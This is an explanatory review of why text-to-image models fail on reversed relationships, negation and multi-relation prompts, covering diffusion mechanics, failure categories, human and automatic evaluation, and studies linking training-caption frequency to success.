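# Why text-to-image models fail on unusual object relationships and complex scenes

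## How a sentence becomes an image, and what counts as a failure

Text-to-image models produce an image from a written description, called the prompt. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Simple requests mostly succeed. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people check images that four recent models made from short prompts, which a language model had first expanded. The prompts named one or two kinds of object, some with a colour, a number or a position, and at least 94.8% of each model's images were right.

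Prompts that reverse a familiar relationship ("a mouse chasing a cat"), contradict how the world normally works or set many conditions at once fail far more often. The model may draw the cat chasing the mouse, leave out the mouse, or merge the two animals into one body. The training images may contain too few such scenes, the model may lose the word order when it converts the prompt into numbers, or the words may affect the wrong parts of the picture. Choosing between these competing explanations requires some knowledge of how the models work and some agreement on which images are wrong.

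### From prompt to image

Much of the research concerns diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to make an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely studied family of open models.

A text encoder first turns a prompt such as "a mouse chasing a cat" into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A token's vector can also contain information about other words in the prompt. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", where the vector for "cat" includes information from "blue". Similarly, the vector for "mouse" can include some information from "chasing". The image network receives nothing from the prompt except these vectors,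 so it can distinguish "a mouse chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a mouse", which contains the same words, only if the vectors reflect how the words relate.

Next, a number called the seed fixes a grid of random values. The image network estimates which part of the grid is noise, the sampling procedure removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats. The four models that Zhang and Wan (2025) tested in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* run this cycle 20 to 50 times at their default settings. These steps work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

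The prompt enters at every step through cross-attention, the mechanism by which each region of the image draws on particular words:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes $Q$ from the regions of the latent, and $K$ and $V$ from the token vectors. The product $QK^{T}$ gives a score for each region-token pair. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each row of $Q$ and $K$, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by $V$ gives the region a blend of the tokens' information in those proportions.

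Chefer and colleagues work with a 16 × 16 grid in Stable Diffusion, where each of the 256 regions has its own set of weights. A single word's weights across the grid form that word's attention map. When generation goes well, the map for "mouse" peaks where the mouse appears, but Chefer and colleagues point out that no mechanism ensures that every word gets a region. They also observed that the last steps do not move objects, so the early steps determine which animal runs in front. They therefore stopped intervening halfway through the 50 steps.

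The network acquires its skill at estimating noise from captioned images. For each training example the procedure compresses an image $x$ into a latent $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$, picks a random step $t$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, giving $z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. The network sees the mixture and the caption and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the error

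$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the list of vectors from the text encoder, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images, captions, noise and steps. The formula has no term for who chases whom, so the network learns this only as far as it improves the noise estimate on the training images, and captioned pictures of mice chasing cats are presumably rare.

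A network trained this way often follows its prompt too loosely, so most systems add a correction at generation time. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed running the network twice at each step, with the condition and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $c$ is the condition (the encoded prompt), $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the estimate without it, $w$ is the guidance strength, and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the estimate the sampler uses. One network can produce estimates both with and without the prompt because training randomly replaces the condition with an empty token in a fixed share of cases.

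*A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the other common form, which takes the estimate without the prompt and adds $s$ times the difference between the estimates with and without it. The two forms are equivalent when $s=1+w$. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the prompt has no effect at $s=0$, that $s=1$ gives the plain conditional model, and that higher values also push the image away from what the model would have generated without the prompt. Suppose the estimate for one entry in the grid is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At $s=7.5$, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the sampler uses 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25.

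Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces their variety. But guidance can only amplify a difference that the prompt already makes to the network's output. If the network responds to "a mouse chasing a cat" much as it responds to "a cat chasing a mouse", stronger guidance pushes the image further toward a cat chasing a mouse, whichever the prompt asked for.

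### Other designs and rewritten prompts

Current systems depart from this recipe to varying degrees. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) notes that most large models now use a transformer as the denoising network. The original Stable Diffusion used an older design called a U-Net. Flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, learn which direction to move to get from noise to an image.

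Autoregressive models, a bigger departure, cut the image into a sequence of pieces and predict each piece from the prompt and the earlier pieces, much as a language model predicts the next word. Rombach and colleagues objected in 2021 that such a sequence imposes an arbitrary order on a two-dimensional picture, but the approach has since reached mass-market products. The *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* reports that OpenAI has confirmed that image generation in GPT-4o is autoregressive and shares the language model's architecture. Multimodal systems of this kind, which handle text and images together, can also plan an image before rendering it. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans, with "high" as the default. Findings about cross-attention in Stable Diffusion may not apply to these systems.

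Commercial products often change the user's prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI documents that its chat model automatically revises requests to the image tool. In its example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves open who wears the scarf, and the revision puts it on the otter. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists a similar rewriter as on by default for the Imagen 4 models. The service returns the rewritten text only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so anyone testing a longer prompt there cannot see the prompt the image model received. Nobody can repeat older tests of DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure service, because the model was retired there on March 4, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*.

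Rewriting a prompt can make the image more accurate. Kamath and colleagues had GPT-4o expand a set of prompts with three to ten elements each, and human raters checked every element in the resulting images. The share of images with every element correct rose from 15.3% to 29.5% for Flux.1-dev, a 2024 model, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Because the image models had not changed, a failure on a short prompt is weak evidence that a model cannot draw the scene at all.

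### Kinds of failure

The prompt "a grey mouse chasing an orange cat" has enough in it to go wrong in all the ways that matter here.

| Failure | An example |
|---|---|
| Reversed roles | An orange cat chases a grey mouse |
| Entity neglect | An orange cat runs alone |
| Attribute on the wrong object | An orange mouse chases a grey cat |
| Implausible collocation | The mouse's body merges into the cat's back |
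| Anatomical distortion | The mouse chases the cat, and the cat has five legs |
| Change under paraphrase | The image is right for this wording and wrong for "an orange cat chased by a grey mouse" |

When a model reverses roles, every object and colour is still in place, and only the relationship is wrong. This is called role collapse when the swap restores the common version of the relationship, as it does here. Entity neglect means leaving out an object that the prompt names. Chefer and colleagues called it "catastrophic neglect" in Stable Diffusion, which produced only the bowl when a prompt included a blue cat and a bowl. They also described wrong "attribute binding", such as a bench that came out yellow when the colour belonged to something else.

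Implausible collocation covers combinations that are neither described in the prompt nor familiar from ordinary experience, such as two fused objects. Anatomical distortion covers a single body with missing, extra, fused or impossibly bent parts. A cat with a mouse's head could be counted as either, or as neglect of the mouse, so a study that counts failures needs a rule for such cases.

One prompt can produce several of these failures. Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025), in *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, write that "a dog to the right of a teddy bear" may yield a dog on the left, a teddy bear with no dog, or a "chimeric hybrid" of both. The categories describe images, so two images in different categories may still share a cause.

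Change under paraphrase, where a model handles two prompts with the same meaning differently, is a separate kind of failure because no single image can show it. Yiflach and colleagues saw this when testing their method on prompts with several spatial relations. The short prompt "a frog above a sneakers below a teapot" worked better than a fuller sentence stating that both relations involved the same sneakers.

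Whether an image is wrong depends on what the prompt asked for, not on how odd the image looks. A picture of a cat chasing a mouse looks natural, but it is wrong if the prompt asked for the reverse. A five-legged cat is an error unless the prompt asked for one. Hayes and colleagues list 27 failure modes and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each. "Opposite of Normal Relation" and "Surreal" test whether a model can produce a requested oddity, while "Anatomical limb and torso accuracy" tests whether it avoids an unrequested one. Flux, the best of the five open models they tested, averaged 51% overall, but human judges found that it got 93% of the colour-binding prompts right, 53% of the anatomical ones and 7% of the opposite relations.

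### Scoring an image

Researchers check every other measure against human ratings, but raters' answers depend on what they are asked. A rater who sees a mouse chasing a five-legged cat may mark it down for the legs when the study is about the chase. Kamath and colleagues therefore asked separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, though they needed only the first answer. Three people judged each image, and they were unanimous on only 85.1% of them, even with prompts as plain as "a dining table". Raters disagree even about colour. In *DefaultShift* (2026), three raters labelled each of 300 images, and their agreement was 0.71 for colour and 0.64 for background, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main weakness of human rating is its cost, since Kamath and colleagues needed more than 23,000 judgments to cover eight models on one benchmark.

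Object detectors offer a cheaper way to check images. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, runs a detector to find the objects named in the prompt, uses a second model to identify each object's colour, and works out relative position from the coordinates of the boxes drawn around them. The boxes can show that one animal is to the left of another, but not whether it is chasing or fleeing. The detector also recognises only the categories in COCO, the set of photographs it was trained on, where "mouse" means a computer mouse.

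For the study of unusual scenes, the detector's worst weakness is its bias toward familiar combinations, the same bias it is supposed to measure in image models. *Echo-4o* (2025) shows it rejecting correct images of a "green hotdog", apparently because hot dogs and green rarely go together. GenEval has also become less accurate with age. Kamath and colleagues found its scores within about 3 points of human judgment for two older Stable Diffusion models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 review 227 images that GenEval's detector had failed, and 190 passed. The review covered only failed images, so it cannot show how many bad images the detector lets through. Newer detectors do better. The one in *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with negation, passed 85.0% of the images that human raters had passed, against 82.0% for the best vision-language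 judge, though it also passed more images that it should have failed.

Vision-language judges, models that answer questions about pictures, can at least take a question about chasing. The simplest method is VQAScore:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid\text{image},\ \text{"Does this image show \{prompt\}?"})$$

This is the probability that the judge gives to the answer "yes". We can't tell from this number alone whether the mouse is missing or running the wrong way. TIFA, another method, uses a language model to break the prompt into $N$ questions and reports the share that the judge answers as expected, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i=a_i]$, where $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the judge's answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the two answers match and zero otherwise.

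The main problem with judges is that they make mistakes that are hard to predict. Kamath and colleagues found that judges were stricter than people on verbs, such as "chasing", and that VQAScore agreed less with people on images from generators newer than the judge. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a judge asked directly matched the human answer on only 68.4% of 117 questions that required it to locate evidence in the image. The benchmark's full procedure, which adds a step for locating evidence, agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 pass-or-fail decisions. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how much the added step helps. Zhang and Wan raised almost every pixel value by one level out of 256, a change that no viewer can see, and VQAScore moved by 0.44 points on average and by more than 10 in the worst case.

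### Why one image proves little

Each seed starts the process from different noise, so the same prompt gives a different image with each seed. A model that makes the mouse the chaser in 20% of its images will succeed on the first attempt one time in five, and will fail every time in about 11% of ten-image series ($0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$). The same model can therefore produce both outcomes, even though people share screenshots of either one as proof of what it can or cannot do.

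Large benchmarks reduce the effect of the random seed but don't eliminate it. Zhang and Wan ran four models on 1,000 captions with three different seeds, generating one image per caption each time. Under two of their three automatic scores, the ranking of the models changed with the seed. The ranking stayed the same under VQAScore, but Stable Diffusion 3, which averaged about 4.5 points more than Stable Diffusion XL, scored higher on only about 60% of the prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimated the random error of a benchmark score with one image per prompt at 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four seeds per prompt cut these errors to 0.6 and 1.2. The improvements of 2 or 3 points that Kamath and colleagues describe as typical of new papers on GenEval are not much larger than the single-image errors.

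Testing how a paraphrase affects the image requires many seeds for each wording. Even images made from the same wording differ when their starting noise differs, so comparing one image from each wording can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the noise.

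## Human ratings of ordinary, reversed and combined relationships

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's newest image model. They took 15 basic relations from research on perception and child development. Eight were physical (in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over, tied to), and seven were "agentic", meaning that someone has to act (pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping, hindering). For each relation, they randomly drew five pairs from six objects and six agents, including a teacup, a robot and an iguana, which gave 75 short prompts. They showed people 18 images for each prompt, 1,350 in total, which was enough to average out much of the random variation between seeds.

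Each of the 169 raters saw ten grids of images and clicked every image that matched the sentence above the grid. About 23 people judged each image. The agreement rate is the share of raters who accepted each image, averaged over all the images. An image that half the raters accepted counts as 0.5, so both wrong images and debatable ones lower the rate.

Average agreement was 22.2%, with 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for agentic ones. Only "touching", "helping" and "kicking" scored reliably above 25%, and no relation scored reliably above 50%. Agentic relations may have scored higher partly because raters were generous. Conwell and Ullman suspected that someone who sees one robot touching another, under the words "a robot helping a robot", can persuade themselves that it is helping.

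Agreement also varied widely within a relation. Prompts with "touching" averaged 42%, but "a child touching a bowl" got 87% and "a monkey touching an iguana" got 11%. If the model had learned what touching looks like, its success should depend less on who is touching what. Conwell and Ullman concluded that many of the successes came from familiar scenes. They also noted that DALL-E 2 easily drew "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". The raters never scored that example, and it changes the preposition as well as the order of the nouns, whereas a proper test would swap only the nouns.

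### Reversing the roles in DALL-E 3

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, ran such a test on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. They first repeated the older study, but changed 25 of its 75 prompts because the content filter rejected some. For example, they replaced "kicking" with "hugging", "hitting" with "chasing", and the iguana prompt that had produced such poor results with "a monkey touching a teacup". To rule out automatic rewriting, they resubmitted each request until the final prompt exactly matched the one they had submitted. Thirty students then judged ten images per prompt.

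Agreement was higher for DALL-E 3 than for DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "on", "near" and "in", it rose from below 40% to above 80%. A paired comparison gave t(49) = 8.552, p < .001. The 49 degrees of freedom correspond to 50 pairs, the number of prompts Fu and colleagues had left unchanged, so the easier substitutes probably did not inflate this result. The substitutes may, however, have raised DALL-E 3's agreement in the comparisons for single relations. Another 42 students rated the images one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings put the relations in much the same order.

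For the reversal experiment, Fu and colleagues chose the three physical relations ("near", "on" and "in") and three agentic relations ("touching", "helping" and "kicking") on which DALL-E 3 had done best, then replaced "kicking" with "chasing" because of the filter. They took five prompts for each relation and swapped the nouns, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". This produced 30 pairs of prompts and 600 new images, which 38 students judged.

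The reversed prompts got lower agreement (t(29) = 3.668, p = 0.001), though the size of the drop varied across pairs. Dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs gives a rough effect size of $3.668/\sqrt{30}\approx 0.67$, so the average drop was about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the drops. The gain over DALL-E 2 was 1.21 on the same measure.

When the nouns were reversed, agreement fell sharply for "on", "in" and "chasing" but hardly at all for "near", "touching" and "helping". "Near" and "touching" are symmetric, so if a teacup is near a bowl, the bowl is also near the teacup. Prompts with these two words work as a control because reversing the nouns doesn't change the scene. DALL-E 3 handled these reversals but had trouble when the new order described a different scene.

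"Helping" isn't symmetric, so it needs another explanation. Conwell and Ullman suspect that raters were generous, and that would explain it. If a picture of a man and a robot can pass for either one helping the other, swapping their roles won't lower the ratings.

For reversed prompts, Fu and colleagues also sorted the errors in the images that fewer than 20% of raters had accepted. The vast majority of these images showed either the wrong relation or the right relation with the roles swapped. Few had a missing or wrong animal or object. This counts against one of their suggestions, that current models struggle mainly with scenes of several objects and less with relations. A reversed prompt names the same two things as the ordinary one, and most of the failed images contained both.

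Each relation has only five pairs, so the evidence for any one of them is limited, and the drop could be larger or smaller for relations that were not tested. Reversal can also make a scene physically awkward. Conwell and Ullman had always used a box or a bowl as the container in their "in" prompts, so a reversed prompt may describe a box inside a teacup. An image model could fail at that even without a bias toward familiar scenes. "Chasing" is a clearer test, because a rabbit behind a tiger is no more physically awkward than a tiger behind a rabbit.

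### Whether rarity explains the drop

Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to DALL-E 3's training data, in which reversed scenes are presumably rare. To test this, they used a GPT-3 language model to estimate how likely each prompt is as a piece of English:

$$LL=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token of the prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the probability that the language model assigns to a token given the earlier ones. They found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.090 between this likelihood and the raters' agreement (p = 0.027).

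A correlation of 0.090 is very little support. Its square is 0.0081, so the likelihood ranks account for less than 1% of the variance in the agreement ranks. The p-value is also too low, because it was calculated as if the 600 images were independent, when they come from only 60 prompts and so have at most 60 different likelihoods. With 60 independent prompts, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.5. Averaging the agreement scores of each prompt's ten images first would remove some noise and might raise the correlation, but it is unclear by how much.

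GPT-3's likelihood for a prompt is a poor proxy for how common the scene is in DALL-E 3's training data. The measure sums over every word, so long prompts and rare nouns get low likelihoods whatever relationship they describe. Comparing the two prompts within each pair would largely remove this effect. If rarity were the cause, the pairs with the largest fall in likelihood should also show the largest fall in agreement, but the published correlation pools all the images. A more basic problem is that GPT-3 learned from text and DALL-E 3 from captioned images, so a scene that GPT-3 rates as likely because it is common in stories can still be rare in DALL-E 3's training data.

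So the correlation barely supports the rarity explanation, though the measure is also too crude to refute it. The sharp drop on "chasing" and the swapped roles in the failed images are better evidence that the models are biased toward familiar scenes.

Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, found a much stronger correlation with a different measure. They had people rate DALL-E 3's images for 35 prompts with physical relations, such as "a potato under a spoon", and looked up how often each prompt's wording occurs in Google Books. Only two full prompts occurred at all, so they split each prompt into overlapping halves ("a potato under" and "under a spoon") and averaged the two frequencies. This average had a rank correlation of 0.43 with agreement (95% interval 0.11 to 0.63), which corresponds to about 18% of the variance in ranks.

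Part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.090 probably comes from averaging, since Conwell and colleagues combined 18 images per prompt before computing the correlation. Their correlation may also partly reflect how hard each relation is to draw. Phrases with "in" are common in books and phrases with "tied to" are rare, but "in" is also one of the easier relations. Separating the effect of frequency from that of difficulty would require counts from the training captions, for prompts that differ only in who does what.

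### Negation, number and planned layouts

Conwell and colleagues tested relations along with several other things, using 178 raters in all and the same grids of 18 images. They left out agentic relations this time because pictures of them are too ambiguous. They point out that people would accept a picture of a robot and a human holding hands as "helping", and that most would also accept it as "hindering".

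| What the prompt asked for | System | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A physical relation between two objects | DALL-E 3 | 45% |
| The same relations | Stable Diffusion with a layout from GPT-4 | 29.4% |
| "Something that is not" a named thing, exact wording | DALL-E 3 | 12.3% |
| The same, after GPT-4 rewrote the prompt | DALL-E 3 | 40.7% |
| One object | DALL-E 3 | about 75% |
| Six objects | DALL-E 3 | about 9% |

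This study also found a large improvement, with 45% for relations compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. The absolute level is harder to interpret. Conwell and colleagues' raters gave "near" 68.1%, but the students in Fu and colleagues' study gave it more than 80%. The two groups saw different prompts and images, and the first was recruited online for pay while the students took part for course credit. A score of 100% is also not a realistic ceiling, since even requests for one object got only about 75%. Extra objects may explain some of that shortfall, because a follow-up with automatic object detectors found that DALL-E 3 drew too many objects for requests from one up to roughly 48.

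Models fail on negated and reversed prompts in a similar way. Naming a thing tends to make it appear, regardless of the rest of the sentence. When the prompt asked for something that was not a potato, DALL-E 3 drew a potato. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts helped, but only about 13% of the rewrites replaced the unwanted object with another. About 71% kept its name and added alternatives, and the unwanted object often still appeared in the image. With reversed prompts, both animals appear, but the grammar has too little effect on which one runs in front.

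Conwell and colleagues tested a possible remedy, a "grounded diffusion" system that plans the picture first. GPT-4 turns the prompt into a layout of labelled boxes, and a modified Stable Diffusion fills them in. Raters judged it worse than DALL-E 3 overall. The two scored similarly on "near" (66.8% against 68.1% for DALL-E 3), but grounded diffusion scored much lower on "covering" (14.3% against 54%).

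One reason for the gap is that the layouts use flat boxes, which can't show that one object hides another. For a blanket covering a potato, GPT-4 placed a small potato box inside a large blanket box, which would also fit a potato lying on a blanket. "Tied to" and "hanging over" caused a different problem, because they need a string or some other support that the prompt doesn't mention.

DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion differ in training data, captions and architecture, so this comparison doesn't show that planning hurts. A fair test would run the same Stable Diffusion model with and without the boxes. But the "covering" case shows that an image can go wrong before the image model runs.

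### Two relations in one prompt

Fu and colleagues' last experiment on DALL-E 3 used 60 prompts that each linked three things with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Thirty-seven students judged 600 images. A few combinations did fairly well, including "in" with "in" and "helping" with "near", but most had low agreement.

Some decline is unavoidable, because the image now has to get two things right. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, give a way to tell whether the decline is larger than that. With two conditions, their ratio is

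$$\rho=\frac{F}{F_1F_2}$$

where $F$ is the share of images that meet both conditions, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the success rates for each condition. If the two succeed or fail independently, $\rho$ equals 1. Suppose a model gets each of two relations right 80% of the time. It should get both right in 64% of images, and if it manages only 40%, $\rho$ is about 0.63 and the relations are interfering with each other.

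Fu and colleagues asked only whether the whole image matched, so their ratings aren't enough to calculate $\rho$. Adding a second relation also adds a third object, and either could lower the ratings. The style setting also confounds the comparison. Fu and colleagues used DALL-E 3's "natural" style for the 75 basic prompts and its "vivid" style for the combined ones, after noticing that "vivid" worked better on reversed prompts. Conwell and colleagues found that "natural" did somewhat better on their own prompts. The ordinary prompts from the reversal experiment are a fairer baseline because they also used "vivid", but they cover only relations that DALL-E 3 handles well.

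Other human ratings of DALL-E 3 show a similar pattern. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) reports that the model's average rating fell from 4.3 on basic prompts to 3.4 on advanced ones. The lower score indicates "several discrepancies" between image and prompt.

### What people have rated since DALL-E 3

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had people score a 2025 or 2026 system on matched ordinary and reversed prompts. Hayes and colleagues reported a low human score for "opposite" relations, but it was for Flux, an older model. *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) tested reversed actions on DALL-E 3 and several open models, but it relied mainly on VQAScore and used human raters mostly to compare a repaired model with its rivals.

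*Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that interpret images, but it also provides the closest thing to a human rating of a newer image generator. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make 400 scenes with reversed roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. Five people then chose between the ordinary description and the reversed one, and they picked the reversed one about 95% of the time, usually within a few seconds. Gemini can evidently draw such scenes clearly, but the study doesn't show how often it does so, because a language model had first expanded each short sentence into a detailed description and annotators had removed the unclear images.

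Most newer evaluations use people only to check an automatic judge, or not at all. Vatsa and colleagues describe this shift in their review of 15 benchmarks. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026), which includes OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, four annotators checked 10% of the benchmark, and the automatic evaluator matched their judgments with 87.1% accuracy. Automatic scores for ordinary composition are now high. Google's Nano Banana Pro, for example, averages 89.7 out of 100 in *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025). *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) concludes from example images that GPT-4o excels at object relationships. Neither result covers reversed roles separately.

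Automatic judges are also most likely to mislead when roles are reversed. When Fu and colleagues split their raters into two random groups, the groups' scores for the images correlated at 0.91. Scores from five vision-language models correlated with the human average at only 0.43 to 0.56. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these models, since an average over about 15 people is steadier than one model's score, and the models are now old.

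In Ling and colleagues' more recent results, Grok-4.3 chose the right description of reversed scenes 89.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.5%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Instruct, an open model, scored 38.0%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. When shown a correct picture of an unusual scene, it usually chose the description of the familiar version.

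## Counts of training data and tests of reversed roles

A model asked for a mouse chasing a cat may draw a cat chasing a mouse. Training data could cause this error in two ways. Pictures of mice chasing cats may be too rare for the model to learn the scene, or pictures of cats chasing mice may be so common that they override the prompt. Papers often treat these two explanations as one. For example, *RADIANCE* (2026), which deals with unusual attributes such as a dolphin with thorns, argues that the ordinary dolphin dominates because the combination is rare.

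If rarity alone causes the failures, a model should do about equally badly on all equally rare scenes. If the common reverse of a scene interferes, the model should do worse on "a mouse chasing a cat", because "a cat chasing a mouse" is common, than on an equally rare scene that has no common reverse.

### Counting who does what in the captions

Testing these predictions directly requires a model whose training captions are public, so Lovering and Pavlick (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*. They ran a grammar parser over about 1.3 billion captions from LAION, the web collection the model was trained on, and looked for triads of subject, verb and object, such as (dog, chase, ball). They found one in only about 10% of the captions. Many of the others are fragments like "Suki Round Coffee Table".

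Lovering and Pavlick then picked 769 triads with a wide range of counts, leaving out any that nobody could draw. For each triad, they generated one image from a prompt such as "A photograph of a dog chasing a ball", had five people rate how well it matched the prompt on a five-point scale, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

Each prompt has two main counts. SVO is the number of captions with the requested triad, and OVS is the number with the subject and object swapped. The regression is

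$$A=b_0+b_1\log_{10}(\text{SVO}+1)+b_2\log_{10}(\text{OVS}+1)+W+\varepsilon$$

where $A$ is the alignment rating, $W$ stands for five terms that count how often the single words appear in each role in other captions, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logarithm makes each tenfold rise in a count worth the same amount. If rarity matters, $b_1$ should be positive, and if the reverse interferes, $b_2$ should be negative.

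Suppose the prompt is "a dog chasing a ball" and no caption has a ball chasing a dog. Lovering and Pavlick estimated $b_1$ at 0.31 for such prompts. If the captions contained the triad 99 times instead of 9, the logarithm would rise from 1 to 2 and the predicted rating by 0.31. That is slightly more than one step on the raters' scale, such as the 0.25 between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The relationship can't be that steep over the whole range, because going from 9 captions to 9,999 would then add 0.93, nearly the full scale. The raw correlation between frequency and alignment for these prompts was 0.42, so frequency accounts for about 18% of the variance. Conwell and colleagues found a close result for DALL-E 3 using word frequencies from books. Of the 26 prompts whose triad appeared more than 100 times, 18 produced a successful image, which Lovering and Pavlick defined as one with an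 average rating above 0.75.

### The missing effect of the reverse

The results for the reverse are harder to explain.

| Prompts | Effect of the requested triad's count | Effect of the reverse's count |
|---|---|---|
| Requested triad seen, reverse never seen | +0.31 (p < 0.01) | – |
| Requested triad never seen, reverse seen | – | −0.06 (p = 0.38) |
| Both seen, requested triad more common | +0.25 (p < 0.01) | −0.40 (p < 0.01) |
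| Both seen, reverse more common | +0.14 (p = 0.04) | −0.11 (p = 0.11) |
| All prompts together | +0.25 (p < 0.01) | −0.20 (p < 0.01) |

How often the reversed scene appeared in the training data had no significant effect when the model had never seen the requested scene. It mattered most when the prompt asked for the more common of the two versions. Lovering and Pavlick had expected a common reverse to do the most damage when the requested scene was unseen. They write that they found no strong evidence that "horse riding astronaut" fails because "astronaut riding horse" is common.

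They suggest that the unusual prompts may show weaker effects because their images were already poor, but the average rating for unseen triads was 0.44, which left plenty of room for a further drop. The test may have been too weak to detect an effect. A coefficient of −0.06 with a p-value of 0.38 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.07, so a moderate harmful effect is still possible. The true interval is wider, because the regression treats five ratings of one image as five independent observations.

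The same flaw makes the positive results look more certain than they are. When Lovering and Pavlick averaged the ratings for each image first, the p-value for the requested triad's count rose to 0.04 for the more common versions and to 0.23 for the less common ones. That analysis also lists the coefficient for the reverse as −0.10 instead of −0.40. This is probably a misprint, since averaging equal numbers of ratings doesn't change a coefficient, and another analysis that allowed for differences between raters gave −0.41.

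A check in the study's appendix tests role collapse more directly. Lovering and Pavlick showed raters the image made for the less common version, such as "a ball chasing a dog", next to the prompt for the common one. If models draw the familiar scene when given the reversed prompt, these mismatched pairs should get higher ratings as the familiar scene becomes more frequent. The coefficient was 0.04 (p = 0.53), so the frequency of the familiar scene again made no detectable difference.

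Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the usual roles of the individual words matter more. Among unseen triads, ratings fell by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the requested subject appears as an object in other captions (p < 0.01). On this account, "a ball chasing a dog" fails because a ball is usually the object of an action, whatever the subject is. But the pattern did not hold for prompts where both versions occurred and the reversed one was more common (the same coefficient was +0.04 and not significant).

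Among pairs that occur in both directions, the more common versions averaged 0.50 and the less common ones 0.46, a gap of less than a fifth of a step on the rating scale. In Fu and colleagues' study, human ratings of DALL-E 3's images dropped sharply for reversed "chasing". The triads from the captions mostly combine everyday words like "woman", "child" and "dog", and many may be nearly as natural in one direction as in the other.

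### Errors in the counts

The parser made many mistakes. In a sample of 100 captions where it had found a triad, it should have found none in 36 and was clearly right in only another 36. It also missed a triad in 5 of 100 captions where it had found none. It found none in more than 1.2 billion captions, so at that rate it would have missed about 60 million triads, more than the roughly 48 million it clearly got right. These totals are rough because each sample had only 100 captions.

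Errors like these don't bias the regression much if they affect all triads in the same proportion. A bigger risk is that a triad counted as unseen occurs in captions the parser misread. For four of the unseen triads, Lovering and Pavlick looked for captions containing all three words and found no real examples in the sentences they sampled. Their counts also leave out any picture whose caption doesn't mention the action. The image network still learns something about cats and mice from a photo of a cat chasing a mouse with the caption "Tom, 2009".

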